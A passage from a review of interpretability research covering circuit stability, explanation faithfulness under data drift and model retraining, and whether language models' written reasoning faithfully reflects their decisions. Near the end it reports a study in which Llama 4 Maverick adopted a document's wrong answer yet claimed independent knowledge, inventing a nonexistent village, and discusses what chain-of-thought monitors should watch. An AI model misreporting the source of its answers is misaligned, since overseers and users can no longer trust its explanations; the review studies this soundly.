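The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Continuing a repeated sequence is a form of copying, and all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs on that task transferred in both directions. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten unrelated words from their own task in one model, the circuits still transferred well. The two-way failures came from tasks that the Pythia study didn't include.

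Part of the remaining difference comes from the thresholds. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two lower frequency bands answered 92.1 percent of the higher bands' prompts, while circuits from the higher bands answered only 71.7 percent of the lower bands' prompts. By Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, because the larger low-frequency circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Size can't explain the one-way transfers in Rai and colleagues' study, where every circuit had the same share of edges.

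Overlap alone does not distinguish the two sets of results. The largest Pythia model's circuits overlapped by 0.37 between bands and mostly did the same job, while the seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48. Across all of Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred and 0.55 when only one did. The studies are therefore compatible. A different circuit is weak evidence of a different mechanism, and a two-way transfer failure is much stronger. Repeating the seven failed comparisons with ACDC and several samples per variant would show how many of the failures depend on the method.

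### How much circuits vary without a change of task

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the task stays the same. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: the name task, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a year later than one in the prompt. They resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

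| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The paraphrase row looks best partly because it leaves out the agreement task, on which the Llama circuits had very high error. These errors weaken the whole comparison, because a circuit that disagrees with the model on 44 percent of inputs explains little, and differences between such circuits are weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

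Changing the discovery settings produced even lower overlaps. For the name task on one Llama model, the circuit from one setting had an overlap of 0.071 with the most typical circuit, meaning they shared one of the 14 edges found in either circuit. The two circuits had nine and six edges, and both disagreed with the model on 69 percent of inputs. The settings do matter, but this low overlap mostly reflects how small and unfaithful the circuits were.

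The instability begins before anyone selects a circuit. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly and found that an edge's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. This variation comes from the model, because the same connection matters more for some sentences than for others. With gradient estimates instead of exact patching, the variation was often larger than the average effect. Selecting edges by a cut-off then turns small differences in these scores into different circuits.

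Better methods and more data can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a modified version of EAP-IG whose circuits were more alike across samples of 1,000 examples, with similar faithfulness. It also recommends finding a separate circuit for each prompt template, because different templates activated distinct circuits, which fits Rai and colleagues' results. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more stable with more images. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that aims to guarantee the same circuit under limited changes to the dataset.

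Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The Pythia circuits worked on each other's prompts, but they would probably fail this standard because their average overlap within a band ranged from 0.385 to 0.795. Overlap is much less useful for deciding whether two circuits do the same thing than for deciding whether to trust an individual edge.

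*Explanation Multiplicity* varied the analysis choices on one task in GPT-2 small, using only options from published methods. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, but their behaviour was almost unrelated, with an agreement score of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that circuits may be interchangeable only when the same method produced them. The result doesn't directly contradict the Pythia study, which changed the words but kept the analysis choices fixed.

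### Circuit stability and generalization

If a model uses the same mechanism for every version of a task, it should cope better with versions it has rarely seen. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this idea without selecting a circuit. Sun scored every edge by how much removing it affected performance, then compared the edge rankings between groups of problems. This avoids a sharp cut-off, so tiny differences in score can't add or drop an edge.

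For addition, Sun divided problems into 64 groups by how many digits each of the two numbers had, from one to eight. In Gemma-2-2B, the rankings formed about five families. Problems that put the longer number first were in a different family from problems that put it second. Although the order doesn't change the sum, the model's accuracy could differ by more than 20 percent between the two orders.

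Logical expressions gave a similar result in another small model, phi-1.5. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes its answer, but the model's edge rankings changed and its performance fell by 40 percent. The rankings also changed for expressions that contained "and", where parentheses can change the answer, but performance held steady. Sun concludes that more stability isn't always better, and that a shift in the circuit is a warning sign only when nothing in the task explains it.

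Sun also found that two larger models had more stable edge rankings and higher accuracy on sports questions when asked to write out their reasoning. However, Sun had divided these questions at random, so the stability score partly measures sampling variation.

These results show that unstable circuits and poor generalization can occur together, but not that one causes the other. Where a model mostly fails, the edge scores may be unreliable because there is little correct behaviour for a removed edge to disrupt. Unstable circuits also don't always come with poor generalization, since the four larger Pythia models copied rare and common words almost equally well despite their varied circuits. Sun didn't run a transfer test. Testing each addition family's circuit on the other families' problems would help show whether the model adds in five different ways.

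## Do explanations stay faithful when the data or the model changes?

A model in use for a year may receive data unlike its training data. Its owner may also replace it with an updated version while staff keep using explanations made for the old one. Even if the data stays the same, training the same kind of network twice can produce two equally accurate models that use different evidence.

Each situation needs its own test of faithfulness. When the data change, a tester should check the new explanations against the same model. After a model update, the tester should check the old explanations against the new model. When comparing two equally accurate models, the tester should check each explanation against the model it came from.

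### A fraud detector over time

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested a fraud detector on a public set of card transactions in time order. The earliest 60 percent (354,324 transactions) served as training data, and the rest formed four successive windows of 59,054 each. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags transactions that are isolated after only a few splits. The explainer, ExIFFI, scores a feature highly if splits on it did much to isolate the transaction. Ozechi kept one forest fixed throughout and trained four others, each on a single window.

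In every window, between 54 and 70 percent of the 376 features were distributed significantly differently than in the training data. Two tests found no sign that the link between the features and fraud had changed. A separate classifier trained on the old data did about as well on the later windows, and knowing which transactions were fraudulent didn't help distinguish old transactions from new ones. The study therefore mostly concerns a change in the inputs, although both tests could have missed a subtler change in the nature of fraud.

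To measure faithfulness, which the paper calls fidelity, Ozechi replaced a transaction's five highest-scoring features with their medians from the training period:

faithfulness = |score after replacement − original score| ÷ |original score|

The explanations contained information about the forest, since replacing only the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. For the top 20 features, the ratio was 12.2. The table gives the results for the fixed forest. F1 combines the share of fraud that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

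| Measure | First window | Fourth window |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Faithfulness | 0.0349 | 0.0317 |
| Share of importance on the top five features | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Effective number of features | 206 | 222 |

Faithfulness fell by 9.1 percent, while the correlation between the importance rankings of neighbouring windows stayed at 0.81 to 0.83. Measured faithfulness can therefore fall even when rankings are fairly stable.

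F1 also fell, by about a quarter, and Ozechi concedes that it and faithfulness "degrade together". The results therefore don't support Ozechi's claim that detection metrics don't reveal a loss of faithfulness. Ozechi also concludes that owners should monitor faithfulness separately. A better argument for doing so is that F1 requires confirmed cases of fraud, which may arrive late, whereas the replacement test requires only the model and the transactions.

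Comparing the forests with each other separates the two properties more clearly than comparing them over time. The retrained forests generally detected fraud better than the fixed one, but the fixed forest had the highest faithfulness score in all four windows. Part of its lead may come from how the test works, because the fixed forest also concentrated more of its importance on a few features, which raises scores on removal tests like this one.

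The same problem affects the 9.1 percent fall. The fixed forest's importance spread over more features as time passed, so a perfect explanation might also have scored lower in the fourth window. The forest trained on the fourth window scored lower on that window (0.0289) than on the first (0.0306), which it had never seen, so distance from the training data may not be the cause. Something about the later transactions probably lowered the score for every forest. The study used one dataset, one kind of detector and one explainer, so it can't show how common such a fall is.

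### Old explanations of an updated model

Ozechi then tested whether the original forest's explanations still worked for new forests trained on all the data up to each window. For each transaction, Ozechi replaced the five features that the old explanation ranked highest and measured how much the new forest's score changed. The change was 72 to 77 percent as large as when the features came from a fresh explanation, and 14 to 16 times as large as when they were chosen at random. The gap between old and fresh explanations didn't widen from the first window to the fourth.

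The loss of about a quarter of the explanations' effect may come from retraining itself rather than from drift. Isolation Forests split at random, so two forests trained on the same data can rank features differently. The steady gap fits this possibility, but confirming it would require testing whether explanations from one such forest also have only about 75 percent of the effect of fresh ones from the other. The updates were also fairly mild, since the original training data made up at least 60 percent of each successor's. A model trained on entirely new data might share less with its predecessor.

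Replacing a model doesn't make its old explanations false. If a bank blocked a payment in March and replaced its model in June, the March explanation still describes that decision. Running the new model on the same payment could give a reason that played no part in the decision. Explaining the new model's decisions with the old model is also a mistake. US credit-denial notices must describe the factors that the lender actually scored, which rules out both mistakes.

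### Explainers that learn from data

An explainer trained on earlier data can go out of date. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders. These small networks rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned directions, which researchers try to interpret. When the model's input changes from web text to financial filings, for example, its activity may shift towards directions that the explainer barely covers.

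Lim and colleagues measure this misalignment as a distance between the directions the model mainly uses on the new data and those the explainer mainly covers. They prove that the amount of activity the explainer misses but better-chosen directions would capture lies between two multiples of the squared distance. To correct the misalignment, they adjust the explainer's directions using about 2,000 samples of the model's activity on the new data. This changes neither the language model nor how strongly each input activates each of the explainer's features.

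They tested faithfulness by removing the 32 features that the explainer ranked highest and measuring how far the model's output fell. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the adjustment raised the normalized score for GPT-2 Small from 0.737 to 0.963. The model hadn't changed, so the gain came entirely from the explainer. For the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

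Lim and colleagues call the misalignment a "faithfulness gap", but closing it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. When they only rotated the directions, the misalignment fell to zero but the GPT-2 score dropped from 0.74 to 0.44, so they also had to refit the directions to the new activity.

### Why a simplified explanation can fail on new data

Some explanations are small models that imitate a larger one on every input, such as a short rule meant to summarize a neural network. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a shift in the data can expose the errors of such an explanation without harming the model it is compared with. The theorem makes three assumptions:

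- The loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) is always between 0 and some maximum B.
- On the original data P, the average losses of the explanation and the reference model differ by at most ε₀.
- On some region A of the inputs, the explanation's loss is higher than the reference model's by at least δ on average.

Now let a share λ of the new data come only from A, while the rest resembles the original data. Then:

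explanation's loss − reference model's loss ≥ λδ − ε₀

In the proof, the share from A adds at least λδ to the difference. On the rest, the explanation can be better than the reference model by at most ε₀, so it can offset at most ε₀ of that increase. The reference model's own loss changes by at most λB.

Li takes the true relationship in the data as the reference model and uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to it. But the theorem also covers faithfulness to a model if we treat the model's decisions as the correct answers. The model's loss is then zero, and the explanation's loss is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the model.

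For example, the two-cue model decides "yes" if either cue is above 0.5. Suppose we summarize it with the rule "yes if the first cue is above 0.5". Only the second cue is above 0.5 in 2 percent of the original inputs, and the rule is wrong on exactly those. So ε₀ is 0.02 and δ is 1. If λ is 0.3, the theorem guarantees disagreement on at least 0.3 × 1 − 0.02 = 28 percent of the new inputs. The exact figure is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 = 31.4 percent. The rule's agreement with the model therefore falls from 98 percent to 68.6 percent, although neither the rule nor the model has changed.

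Li describes the necessary shift as small, but the increase in disagreement is proportional to the shift. With λ at 0.03, disagreement in this example would rise only from 2 to about 5 percent. The third assumption can also fail. Li argues that any explanation simpler than a model must be wrong somewhere, but a simpler rule can match a model everywhere if the model contains redundant steps.

The theorem doesn't apply to an attribution for a single input. If SHAP correctly explains one transaction, that explanation stays correct when different transactions arrive next year, and SHAP will compute new scores for those. The theorem still applies to Li's remedy, which combines many explanations into one. The combined explanation is still a simplification, so if it is wrong in some region, a shift towards that region will reveal the error.

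*Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a linear model to imitate a neural network's predictions of Californian house prices, using data from the middle 80 percent of the income range. Within that range, the linear model's error was 0.199 higher than the network's, but for the top 10 percent of incomes it was 0.086 lower. The linear model must have made different predictions from the network for those top incomes, so its greater accuracy there is no evidence that it explained the network faithfully.

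### Equally accurate models with different explanations

In an early study of this problem, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, repeatedly trained networks with the same architecture and data. They changed only details such as the random seed or the order of the training examples. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from, and defined:

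consistency = 1 − 2 × |classifier's accuracy − 0.5|

The consistency score, averaged over pairs of networks, is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. SHAP explanations of networks that detected fluid in chest X-rays with about 76 percent accuracy scored 0.33. For one type of network that read handwritten digits with 99 percent accuracy, the score was only 0.07. Support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training has a single best solution, scored 0.94 on the same digits.

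Two networks with nearly identical heatmaps could have a consistency of 0, because a classifier can use a small but regular difference to identify which network produced each heatmap. The figure of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that a third of each heatmap matched. The support vector machines are a useful control because their high score suggests that SHAP's own noise wasn't enough to separate the explanations.

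Watson and colleagues attribute the differences to the networks. One of their arguments is that consistency correlated only weakly with infidelity (0.4), but this doesn't establish that the explanations were faithful. Their comparison of the digit networks' internal activity is better evidence. Activity was similar in the final layers but differed considerably in the middle layers, as one would expect if the networks reached the same answers in different ways.

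Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness in training. The "Rashomon effect" means that many different models can perform about equally well. On each of five datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, only in dropout (which switches off random units during training), or in all three. They compared two networks' top-ranked features only where both made the same decision.

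Networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top features on the three tabular datasets. The source of randomness mattered less on the two image datasets. Four explainers gave broadly the same pattern. One of them hides parts of the input instead of using gradients, so steep local slopes are unlikely to account for all of the differences. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't prove two networks work differently internally.

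Networks with similar accuracy also made different decisions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point around 86 percent. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks disagreed. An image counts here if any two networks in a large group differ, so a typical pair disagreed much less often.

Explanations of two equally accurate models can differ and both be true. Suppose that nearly every lesion in a set of mammograms has both a jagged edge and a bright centre. One network may learn to rely on the edge and another on the centre. Both would be accurate and would usually agree. Blanking the edge would change only the first network's decision, so a heatmap that marked the edge would be faithful to that network but not to the second. The mammograms alone couldn't show which sign a network relied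 on, because both signs predict a lesion.

A tester can check whether explanations stay faithful when the model changes with a transfer test, which applies each explanation to both networks. The tester also needs a noise floor, which is how much explanations vary between runs on the same network, because Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's randomness can cause more disagreement than retraining.

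Li's simulated credit scores, for which the true influence of every feature is known, show how easily feature rankings can differ between models. The score depends on four features, whose average Shapley values should be 37.5 for recent credit inquiries, 31.25 for length of history, 25 for use of available credit and 24 for missed payments. Li trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and for two of them SHAP ranked missed payments above use of available credit. The true values of these two features are so close that a slight difference between models or a little noise in SHAP is enough to reverse their order. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the models learned substantially different relationships.

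### Explanation shift as a warning sign

A model's explanations may change while its predictions look normal, and the owner could use that change to detect that the data have changed. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define explanation shift as the statistical distance between a model's explanations on its original data and on new data.

In one of their examples, a model adds two inputs. The first input initially lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and then the two ranges swap. The sums have the same distribution as before, so checking the predictions does not reveal the change. But measured against the original input averages of 0.5 and 1.5, the average Shapley value moves from 0 to 1 for the first input and from 0 to −1 for the second. The attributions are faithful both before and after the swap, and the model still does the same addition,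 so the explanation shift comes from the data.

A direct check on the inputs would also catch this swap. Explanations have an advantage when some changes don't matter to the model, because an input that the model ignores keeps Shapley values of zero even when its distribution shifts. They can also detect changes in how inputs relate to each other. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two inputs, then raised the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.2. Tests on the Shapley values found a very clear difference, but tests on each input separately found none.

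Their detector is a classifier trained to distinguish explanations of old data from explanations of new data. They applied it to a model trained on 2014 California census data to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data from other places, the explanations for Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. This shows that the detector responds to real differences between populations, but not that the model predicted commutes badly in Puerto Rico.

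Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy or detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If fraudsters began making purchases that looked exactly like those of honest customers, a fixed model would give the same scores and explanations, but its accuracy would fall.

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether explanations change early enough to be useful. In the two-cue model, the explanation can change before the decision does. If the first cue fades from 1 to 0.2 while the second stays at 0.9, the score falls only from 1 to 0.9 and the decision is still "yes", but the faithful explanation changes from the first cue to the second. The model now depends on a single cue, and the decision will fail if that one fades too.

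Researchers simulated graphs (networks of linked points) in which either of two patterns marked a positive case, then weakened the patterns one after the other. Their model produced a set of possible labels meant to include the right one 90 percent of the time, and they counted a failure when it missed this target. Across four kinds of gradual change, with 30 runs of each, explanations gave a median warning of 8 to 14.5 time steps before the failure. When both patterns disappeared suddenly, the median warning was zero.

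How early the alarm came depended on whether the model could still classify well without the first pattern. For three of the gradual changes, the median warning was 14 to 29 steps for models that could, while the other models' alarms came a median of 3.5 steps too late. For the fourth kind of change, the original measure raised the alarm 14 steps after the failure. The researchers fixed this by adding a second measure, but they did so after seeing the result, which makes the fix less convincing. The original measure also missed all 30 failures caused by extra background links.

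On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial gradual changes, the original measure warned a median of 27 steps ahead and raised no false alarms in 15 stable runs. Two checks that didn't use explanations warned 30 and 32 steps ahead, but raised false alarms in two or three of those runs. Using explanations therefore reduced false alarms but didn't give earlier warnings. None of the methods warned of the one real disruption in the data, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market. Szandala and Raczkowski had no example of a real failure that developed gradually.

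Other evidence is mixed. In Ozechi's fraud data, F1 fell by a quarter while feature rankings stayed fairly similar from one window to the next, so a monitor based on rankings might have missed the drop. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, found a closer link between performance and stable feature importance in models of gene activity. A model applied to another type of cell kept most of its predictive power, and feature importance was fairly stable. From day 2 to day 7 of the experiment, feature importance changed sharply and predictions failed.

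The labels may account for part of this result because they measure the change in activity from day 2 to day 7. That change tends to be smaller when day 2 activity is high and larger when day 7 activity is high, so arithmetic alone could reverse the relationship. Shoeibi and colleagues report the same broad pattern with recomputed labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it if the new labels also used the difference between the two days.

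Explanations miss some failures and react to some harmless changes, so a monitor should combine them with other signals. *FMMO* (2026), a monitoring framework, tracks the stability of explanations and an estimate of accuracy based on the model's confidence. An alarm from either prompts an audit of the model.

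## How do the properties separate when language models explain themselves?

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences that anyone can read, either in a chain of thought before the answer or in a justification after it. These self-explanations don't require a separate explainer. But because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, some of the controls that work for heatmaps and circuits don't work here.

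### When the model is its own explainer

A language model usually picks each word fragment partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different explanation on every run, and sometimes a different answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on self-explanations, argues that testers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

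This variation can come from the model itself, unlike the randomness in SHAP or LIME. A chain of thought is part of the computation, because each sentence the model generates becomes input for the sentences after it. Suppose a model assesses the same loan application twice, starting with the applicant's debts on one run and her steady job on the other. Each opening influences what follows, so the model might approve her both times for different reasons, and both explanations could be faithful. Repeating a prompt still gives a noise floor, but the tester can't attribute all of it to the explainer.

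Asking a language model for an explanation can also change its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which models became less accurate when asked to explain themselves. The model is then explaining a decision it might not have made without the request.

A justification that comes after the answer avoids this problem, but the model may make up reasons that fit. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations reflect introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as any other text and has no separate record of how it reached the answer. But the lack of a separate record doesn't rule out introspection, because attention heads can still draw on the model's internal activity at earlier positions in the text. That activity may hold some information about how the model reached its answer, though only experiments can show whether models use it when they explain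 themselves.

Removal tests also fit language models poorly. A model may predict the same sentiment after a tester deletes every emotional word, because it falls back on what it learned in training. It may refuse to answer a mangled text, and even a deleted comma can change its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that the assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg found behind such tests don't hold for language models. They acknowledge, though, that if an answer stays the same after its supposed reason is removed, that may mean the explanation is unfaithful.

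Another approach is to edit the chain of thought and have the model answer again. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, using three sets of common-sense questions and five ways of prompting the model to reason. They reworded the reasoning, which shouldn't change the answer, and inserted mistakes into it, which should. If an answer survives a serious mistake in the reasoning, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

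A model that changes its answers easily will look faithful on the mistakes test. One prompting method, in which the model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own answer, scored well on the test. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the method's weak performance on the questions, which made its answers more likely to change. The rewording test could serve as a control. If, hypothetically, 30 percent of answers changed after a mistake and 25 percent changed after a harmless rewording, only the 5-point difference would be evidence that the model used the reasoning.

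### Reasoning that shifts with irrelevant details

Many chat assistants store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, tested whether these memories change a model's reasoning on questions where they shouldn't matter. They collected 422 questions that call for judgement and have no checkable answer, such as how to suggest gently that a man with thinning hair should shave his head. Four models answered the questions first without any memory and then with a short detail about the user placed before the question, such as "I have a distinctive nose." The details covered ten categories, including age, occupation and disability. Human annotators checked each detail for relevance to its question, and the researchers dropped the 13 percent of combinations where the detail might be relevant.

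The models wrote their reasoning in numbered steps. A separate language model then gave each step one of 11 value labels, such as "security and stability" or "cultural respect and tradition", which turned each explanation into a sequence of labels. Fang and colleagues compared pairs of sequences using two measures, each running from 0 (identical) to 1.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up the sequences in order and lets one step match several neighbouring steps:

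DTW drift = lowest possible number of mismatched pairs ÷ number of steps in the longer sequence

The second measure, SRI, is the average of two distances. One is the number of labels that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The other compares how often each label appears and ignores order.

For the question about thinning hair, one model's three steps were all labeled cultural respect without memory. With the distinctive nose in memory, the third step's label changed to social justice. One step in three differs, so DTW drift is 0.33. SRI is 0.39, the average of 0.33 for the edit and 0.44 for the label frequencies.

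DTW drift and SRI can give different results. If the sequence C, J becomes C, C, J because the model split one step into two, DTW drift is 0 but SRI is above 0. If C, J becomes J, C, DTW drift is 1, but SRI is only 0.5 because the labels are the same.

Fang and colleagues checked both measures on two of the models with a negative and a positive control. The negative control was meaningless text, such as extra spaces or "Uh," before the question. The positive control was a short account of a major event in the user's life, such as a bereavement or job loss. The table shows how much drift rose above the noise floor, measured in runs with nothing added.

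| Added text | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DTW | Claude Sonnet 4.6, SRI | Qwen3-4B, DTW | Qwen3-4B, SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text | 11.3% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Major life event | 77.8% | 51.1% | 23.2% | 17.8% |

All of the rises for life events were statistically significant, but none of those for meaningless text were. User details fell in between. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, they raised DTW drift by about 30 to 50 percent and SRI by about 20 to 35 percent.

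All ten categories of detail caused significant drift in all four models. Fang and colleagues measure effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Values ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.75 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B, which are large effects by convention. For GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, they ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. The user's transgender status and disability status were usually among the details with the largest effects.

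Length may explain part of this pattern, because drift rose with the length of the added text. The meaningless text was at most a word or so, the user details were mostly one sentence, and the life events were several sentences. Adding a neutral sentence such as "It is raining today" would have shown how much drift comes from any extra sentence and how much from personal details. The labels are also somewhat noisy. The labelling model gave a step the same label 91 percent of the time when rerun, and pairs of different labelling models agreed on only 75 to 80 percent of steps.

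The study also doesn't separate changes in reasoning from changes in the answer. Open-ended answers are hard to classify as the same or different, and people rated the answers as less helpful when the model had a user detail in memory. Some answers even reversed. For example, one question asked whether the user had been wrong to ask a new neighbour if her African children were adopted. Without memory, the model answered that this may have been inappropriate. When the model's memory said the user was conventionally attractive, it answered that the user was not necessarily wrong, and all three labels changed from cultural respect to emotional connection. A stricter test would score the stability of reasoning only among runs that give the same answer.

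DriftLens measures consistency, not faithfulness, and Fang and colleagues state that it covers only the reasoning a model expresses. If the user's looks influenced the model's answer about the neighbour, reasoning that shifted described the decision better than unchanged reasoning would have, and the fault would lie in the decision. Alternatively, the user's looks may have changed the wording of the reasoning steps without affecting the answer.

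Fang and colleagues also trained three small models to drift less. With one method, DTW drift in Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.309 to 0.186. But a model can have no measured drift and still consider an irrelevant detail. After training, one model's steps on the neighbour question were again labelled C, C, C, and it returned to its original answer, so its measured drift was 0. Yet its written steps still speculated about whether the user's attractiveness had something to do with the question.

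### Reasoning that stays while the answer flips

The opposite pattern appears when a document contradicts what a model learned in training. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave eight models 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that named a wrong answer.

For the obscure questions, one prompt showed the model its own earlier answer and then had the user mention a source that contradicted it. Another prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model gave the document's answer under one prompt and the correct answer under the other.

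Jeripity Venkata compared the reasoning in these pairs after deleting phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". A small language model converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The score was the similarity between the two lists in a pair.

| Pair of explanations from the same model | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
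| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

Explanations were 96 percent as similar in pairs with opposite answers as in pairs with the same answer (0.784 ÷ 0.817). Even unrelated explanations score 0.140, so a fairer comparison subtracts that baseline from both scores, which gives (0.784 − 0.140) ÷ (0.817 − 0.140), or 95 percent.

In one example, the question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, and the document called him a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the document under the first prompt and rejected it under the second. Both times it recalled that Seki was an amateur astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. The two texts had a similarity of 0.916.

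These figures show less about faithfulness than they seem to. Most of each explanation consists of facts about the subject that don't depend on the model's answer. A faithful pair of explanations could look like this, with the same evidence in both and only one sentence that differs about which source to rely on. The deleted phrases are also where an explanation would most naturally identify the source the model relied on.

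In the Seki example, Claude first wrote that a politician might share the name, and the second time that the claim didn't fit what it knew. That difference barely affects a similarity score, but it is the stated reason for the change of answer. The instructions also changed between the two prompts, and that change may be the real cause of many of the flips. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a reader can't infer the answer from the facts a model recites. Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that the argument is the wrong thing for a monitor to read is too strong.

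GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably with its answer. Across 12 pairs, the similarity between its explanations was 0.132 lower when the answers were opposite than when they were the same. Under the first prompt it cited specific facts, such as a birthplace in Norway, and under the second it said it lacked specific knowledge. A model that invented new facts to suit each answer would also produce less similar explanations, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o is the most faithful of the eight. The other models had 3 to 13 pairs each, too few to rule out a smaller effect.

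Some models also write hidden reasoning before the explanation that users see. In pairs with opposite answers, the hidden reasoning was less similar (0.709) than the visible explanations (0.787), so the visible text may hide differences in the reasoning. However, most of the gap came from 13 pairs produced by one Gemini model, and hidden reasoning may vary more from run to run, whatever the answer.

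Jeripity Venkata suggests that monitors watch a model's stated confidence instead. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 just before answering. On obscure questions, lower confidence predicted that a model would follow the document, but the subject's fame did not. Confidence also correlated with whether the model had known the fact beforehand, but only weakly (0.134, or about 2 percent of the variation). In the two exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without hidden reasoning, the correlation between confidence and decision was close to zero across all prompts.

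The same study contains clearer examples of unfaithfulness. In 15.2 percent of cases where Llama 4 Maverick adopted a document's wrong answer, it wrote that it had known the answer independently. The figure is roughly 9 percent after a correction for false alarms. In one case, a document gave Douglas County as the answer to a question about The Hague. The model wrote that Douglas County, Nebraska, had a village called The Hague, but no such village exists. The answer almost certainly came from the document, although the model attributed it to its own knowledge. Comparing explanations across runs would not reveal this, because the model could give the same false explanation each time.

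### Self-reports that change after a useless tool

Language models also report on themselves, with statements such as "I'm uncertain" or "I'm stuck". Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether these reports change when the wording around a task changes but the task doesn't. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new requirement each time. The models weren't told that the task was impossible. With every action, they had to describe their state and rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

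In the main runs, the models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their internal state to a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message saying it had done so. In the control runs, they had a tool that only reported that the system was working. Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it used a tool with the rating it gave on its next action.

| Model | Change after the "reset" tool | Change after the status tool |
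|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the reset tool. GPT-5.1's ratings had less room to fall because they started low. No model completed the task in any of the study's 200 runs, including the follow-up experiments.

Some of the fall may come from when the models chose to use the reset tool. Its description included a suggestion to use it at moments of high strain, and an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one anyway. The status tool only partly controls for this, because its description had no such suggestion. In a follow-up experiment, Szeider gave the reset tool a plainer description that didn't mention strain but kept its reassuring message. Ratings still fell by 0.90 for Claude, 1.61 for Gemini and 0.63 for Grok, but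 did not fall for GPT-5.1.

With the original description and a plainer message, ratings fell by 1.29 on average, about as much as in the main runs. Szeider therefore considers the description the main cause. In another follow-up, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions succeeded and to treat the tool's wording as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool. Claude stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

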